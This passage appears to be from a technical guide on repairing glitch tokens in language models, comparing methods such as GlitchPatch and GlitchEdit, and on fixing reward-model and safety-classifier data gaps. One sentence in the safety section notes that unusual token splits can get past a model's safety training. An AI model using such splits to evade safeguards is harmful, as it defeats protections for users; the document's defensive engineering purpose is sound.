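| General knowledge (MMLU) | 45.3% | 22.9% |

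MMLU questions have four possible answers, so the fine-tuned model did no better than guessing. In *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026), full fine-tuning on corrected answers did less harm, lowering the average mathematics score of five models from 31.4% to 25.5% and MMLU from 50.8% to 49.0%.

A safer repair is to freeze everything except the suspect rows and train them on ordinary documents, as Liquid AI did with its new tokens. This works for a rare product name if the developer can find enough varied text about it, but not for a fragment such as " practition", which the tokenizer almost never produces from ordinary text. The developer would have to create examples of the fragment by splitting " practitioner" in an unusual way.

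Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, fine-tuned models on text split into tokens in varied ways, and found that English examples alone also made the models more tolerant of unusual splits in other languages. They used LoRA adapters, which usually leave the embeddings frozen, so a developer who wants to repair the fragments themselves would also need to train their embeddings.

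For spam tokens, further training makes little sense. The developer probably had good reasons to filter out the text that contained them.

### Edit embeddings or activations

GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes a bad token's embedding without training by mixing it with the embeddings of one to ten normal neighbours. This should make the embedding look more ordinary, but the neighbours of an undertrained token may have little to do with its meaning. A more informative starting point might be the average embedding of the smaller tokens that spell the same text, as is done for newly added words. If the model's input and output embeddings are tied, either edit also changes how likely the model is to write the token.

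GlitchCleaner adds a small adapter to the feed-forward parts of some later layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter has less than 0.1% as many parameters as the model, and the software switches it on only when a prompt contains a listed token. The model processes other prompts exactly as before, but once the adapter is on, it affects every word in the prompt and the reply. With the adapter, Gemma-2b-it's mathematics score fell from 11.0% to 9.3% and its MMLU score rose from 38.1% to 40.3%, so some benchmark prompts probably switched it on, which is unsurprising because the list included nearly 30,000 of Gemma's tokens.

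GlitchProber's repair changes activations while the model runs. It identifies neurons that are active for more than 99% of normal tokens and neurons that are inactive for all of them. When a glitch token appears, it adds a constant to the normally active neurons and scales down the normally inactive ones. This moves the activations towards those of a typical token but adds no information about which word the glitch token stands for, so it can help only if the model already has some of that information.

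Changing activations can also slow a model down. Fan and colleagues measured 66 tokens per second for the original Llama 2 model, 63 with their adapter and 12 with a simple version of GlitchProber. In a later comparison, Tang and colleagues found that GlitchProber added about 9% to response time, so the simple version probably caused much of the slowdown.

### Why deleting a merge can break another word

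A developer who can't modify the model can still change the tokens it receives. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token. Deleting the merge rule that creates it gives the model smaller tokens instead, but the tokenizer also builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so that word goes from one token to three. The model then fails tests on "Infrastructure" that it used to pass.

Tang and colleagues deleted the final merge for every glitch token in Llama 3.1 8B. This repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens and broke 9.7% of the normal ones. The model has almost five times as many normal tokens, so the losses outweighed the gains:

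22,026 − 8,110 repaired + 10,336 broken = 24,252.

The failure rate rose from 17.17% of the vocabulary to 18.91%. Deleting earlier merges as well broke even more normal tokens.

Replacing the token's ID after tokenization avoids this damage. The tokenizer still builds "Infrastructure" as usual. The software then checks the finished list of IDs and, if "rastructure" appears as its own token, replaces it with smaller tokens that spell the same text. With the same simple splits as before, this repaired 38.4% of Llama's glitch tokens without changing any normal ones, which would lower the failure rate to about 10.6%.

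### Test each replacement

GlitchPatch improves on those simple splits by choosing a separate replacement for each token:

1. It finds ways to spell the token's text using only normal tokens, adding at most eight tokens. These include combinations that BPE would never produce.
2. It ranks them by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail a few prompts, then keeps the best eight.
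3. It tests these on three check prompts, discards any that fail one, and scores the rest on 12 more.
4. It confirms the winner on four new prompts. If the winner fails any of them, the original token stays.

The score in step 3 is

fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed before − 0.02 × added / 8,

where "fixed" and "broken" count prompts and "added" counts extra tokens. Suppose the original token passes 4 of the 12 prompts. One replacement fixes seven of the failures but breaks one prompt that worked, and adds two tokens. It scores 0.58 − 0.50 − 0.005, or about 0.08. Another fixes six, breaks none and adds three tokens, so it scores about 0.49 and wins.

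This method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate to 2.58%. Allowing combinations outside BPE's own merge history raised the share of glitch tokens repaired in Qwen3.8-27B from 73.8% to 87.5%.

Of Qwen3.8-27B's 29,451 glitch tokens, 1,473 (5.00%) have no alternative sequence to replace them because they are single bytes or other short units. Another 7.5% have alternatives but stayed broken, usually because no alternative worked enough better than the original. For these tokens, the developer has to train or edit the embedding, or filter the input.

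### Check replacements in every language

Replacing IDs works because chat models can often read text that is split in unfamiliar ways. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu, Ahia and colleagues (2025) found that instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4% of their performance when the text was split at random, and up to 90.8% when it was split into single characters. Base models were less reliable because they treated the text as misspelled and imitated the apparent mistakes, so a developer should test replacements separately on a base model.

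Those results don't carry over well to other languages. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found that splitting the whole prompt at random lowered average scores by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces. GlitchPatch changes only the listed tokens and tests each change, so it should do much less harm, but an average over all languages could hide that harm.

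GlitchPatch's reported regression rate of zero is expected for normal tokens tested alone, because a prompt without a listed token reaches the model unchanged. Replacing a listed token can still make an answer worse. Among 489 benchmark questions with a replaced token, five answers went from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

The list of replacements also applies to only one version of the model, so the developer has to rebuild it after any fine-tuning. Rebuilding it took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 GPUs.

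### Why the published fix rates disagree

Tang and colleagues compared four repair methods on the same ten models.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Fixed, counting only repetition failures | Average preparation time | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 22.9% | 2.2 hours | About 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 56.1% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 68.3% | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
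| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 82.2% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

The GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner papers had reported much higher rates for their methods, 50.06% and 86.88%, each on five older models. Both papers counted only repetition failures, but this can't explain the gap, because counting only those failures slightly lowers the rates in the new comparison.

GlitchCleaner's repair rate was 95.09% in its own paper and 68.07% in the later comparison. Both studies tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so differences between models don't explain this drop either. Fan and colleagues trained the adapter to repeat a list of glitch tokens, then scored it on the same tokens with the same kind of prompt, so their result partly measures how well the adapter memorised its training answers. They also left out unreachable and undecodable tokens, which the comparison included. Llama 3's vocabulary has only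 about 1,300 of these, enough to explain at most 6 points of the 27-point drop.

GlitchProber's most comparable results are for two versions of Mistral 7B, where its rate was 37.6% in its own paper and 21.0% in the comparison. The model version, prompts and settings all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

GlitchPatch's lead also comes from a test by its own team, which chose the settings for the competing methods. Two members of that team led the work on GlitchEdit. GlitchPatch also benefits because smaller tokens are easier to spell and count.

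Other results suggest that the benefit is real. After a replacement, the model's loss on the next 32 tokens fell by 3.8% on average, compared with 2.2% for GlitchCleaner. Easier spelling can't explain the improvement, because those tokens were identical before and after the repair. The share of relevant answers to questions about named things rose from 43.7% to 69.3%.

### Filter what can't be repaired

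An application developer who can only send text to a closed model can't replace token IDs, but can rewrite the text. In the earlier example, adding a space to "fortawesome" is enough to get a sensible answer. Rewriting is risky for a password, a file name or a piece of code, where the exact characters matter. In those cases the software can send a placeholder such as "NAME_1" and put the original string back into the reply. Because the placeholder hides the original string from the model, this suits copying and formatting better than questions about what the string means.

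Filters can cause the same problem as deleting merges. For example, a filter that blocks the letters "rastructure" also blocks "Infrastructure". The filter should match whole words or, if the provider allows it, token IDs. Rejecting bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8 is much simpler.

### Safety results lack a control

Repairs may also reduce unsafe answers to harmful requests. In a test of three models by GlitchPatch's team, the unsafe rate fell from 23.4% to 6.1% with GlitchPatch and to 8.8% with GlitchEdit. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports that GlitchEdit reduced the rate from 96.36% to 2.87%, but this result shouldn't be compared directly with GlitchPatch's because the starting rates are so different.

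Measuring how much of the danger comes from glitch tokens would require running the same test with ordinary tokens in their place. Tang and colleagues describe no such control for GlitchPatch, and the GlitchEdit abstract doesn't mention one. If ordinary tokens gave an unsafe rate of 5%, glitch tokens would account for about 18 of the 23.4 points, and the repair would have removed nearly all of their effect. If ordinary tokens gave 20%, glitch tokens would account for only about 3 points, and most of the improvement would need another explanation.

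The automatic judge also disagreed with human reviewers on 7 of 100 sampled answers, so the difference between 6.1% and 8.8% may not mean much. Developers shouldn't rely on token repair in place of other safeguards. They should also retest refusals after adding replacements, because earlier work cited by Ghosh and Jyothi found that unusual splits can get past a model's safety training.

### When to collect more preference data or labels

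More data will fix a reward model or safety classifier only if missing data caused the failure. If splitting a suspect token changes the score a lot, the backbone probably misreads the token, and replacing its ID is quicker than collecting labels. If the score barely changes, the auditor should check the table of comparisons or labels.

New data are most useful where that table has an empty or one-sided cell. In the earlier examples, the reward model needs direct comparisons of code with refusals on programming prompts. The classifier trained on 400 harmful Telugu messages about fraud and no harmless ones needs ordinary Telugu messages about money. If a classifier already ranks harmful messages above similar harmless ones but scores them all too low, it may need only a new threshold.

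Correcting skewed data requires changing the mix, not just adding more of the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces some biases of four reward models to imbalances in the preference dataset they shared, and reports that such models often rely on these patterns more than people do. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one flattering and one plain response, and people preferred the flattering one in 600. Another 1,000 pairs from the same source would leave the share at about 60%, while adding 200 pairs in which people preferred the plain response would bring it to 50%. The developer should find real judgments for those 200 pairs rather than relabel old ones.

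Extra data can also weaken values that a reward model inherits from its backbone. But Christian and colleagues tested only two kinds of value and warn that removing bias across many kinds may take even more data. If the bias remains after a large round of data collection, trying another backbone may be cheaper than collecting more.

### A worked release decision

Suppose a company is about to release a chat assistant that will handle 10 million requests a month. Its audit has four findings, and the team estimates the monthly failures for each by multiplying the number of affected requests by the chance of failure.

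| Finding | Requests affected | Expected failures | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads a drug name | 200 | 120 | High | Replace the token's ID before release |
| 3,000 tokens fail only letter counting | 200,000 | 20 | Low | Leave them alone |
| 600 spam tokens are undertrained | Under 10 | Under 10 | Low | Stop the model writing them |
| The safety classifier misses Telugu fraud | 5,000 | 1,500 | High | Delay the Telugu launch |

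The drug name is rare, but a wrong answer could hurt someone. Replacing its ID takes an afternoon and affects only 200 requests a month. The team tests the replacement on 300 realistic questions. If none fail, the failure rate is probably below 1%, or fewer than two requests a month. Until the replacement passes, the assistant sends questions about the drug to a pharmacist.

The letter-counting tokens appear in far more requests, but only about 1 in 10,000 of those requests asks about spelling or length. Replacing the tokens would change all 200,000 prompts. If answers got worse as often as in GlitchPatch's benchmarks (2 in 489), the repair would make about 800 answers a month worse to prevent 20 failures. That rate is very rough because it comes from only two cases. The benchmarks also had five improvements, but those came from questions that depended on a glitch token, and few of these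 requests depend on letter counts.

The spam tokens aren't worth training. Removing them from the output has almost no downside, and the model can still write the same text with shorter tokens if needed.

Changing the tokens won't help the classifier. The team expects 5,000 fraudulent Telugu messages a month, and the classifier would miss 30% of them. Collecting and checking new labels will take several weeks, so the company releases the assistant in its other languages first. If it can't delay Telugu, it needs people to review the Telugu messages.

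If the team plans to fine-tune the model, it should do so before making the other repairs, because new weights would make the drug-name replacement out of date. It should then build the replacement, set the classifier's threshold, and run the final tests on the exact combination it will release.
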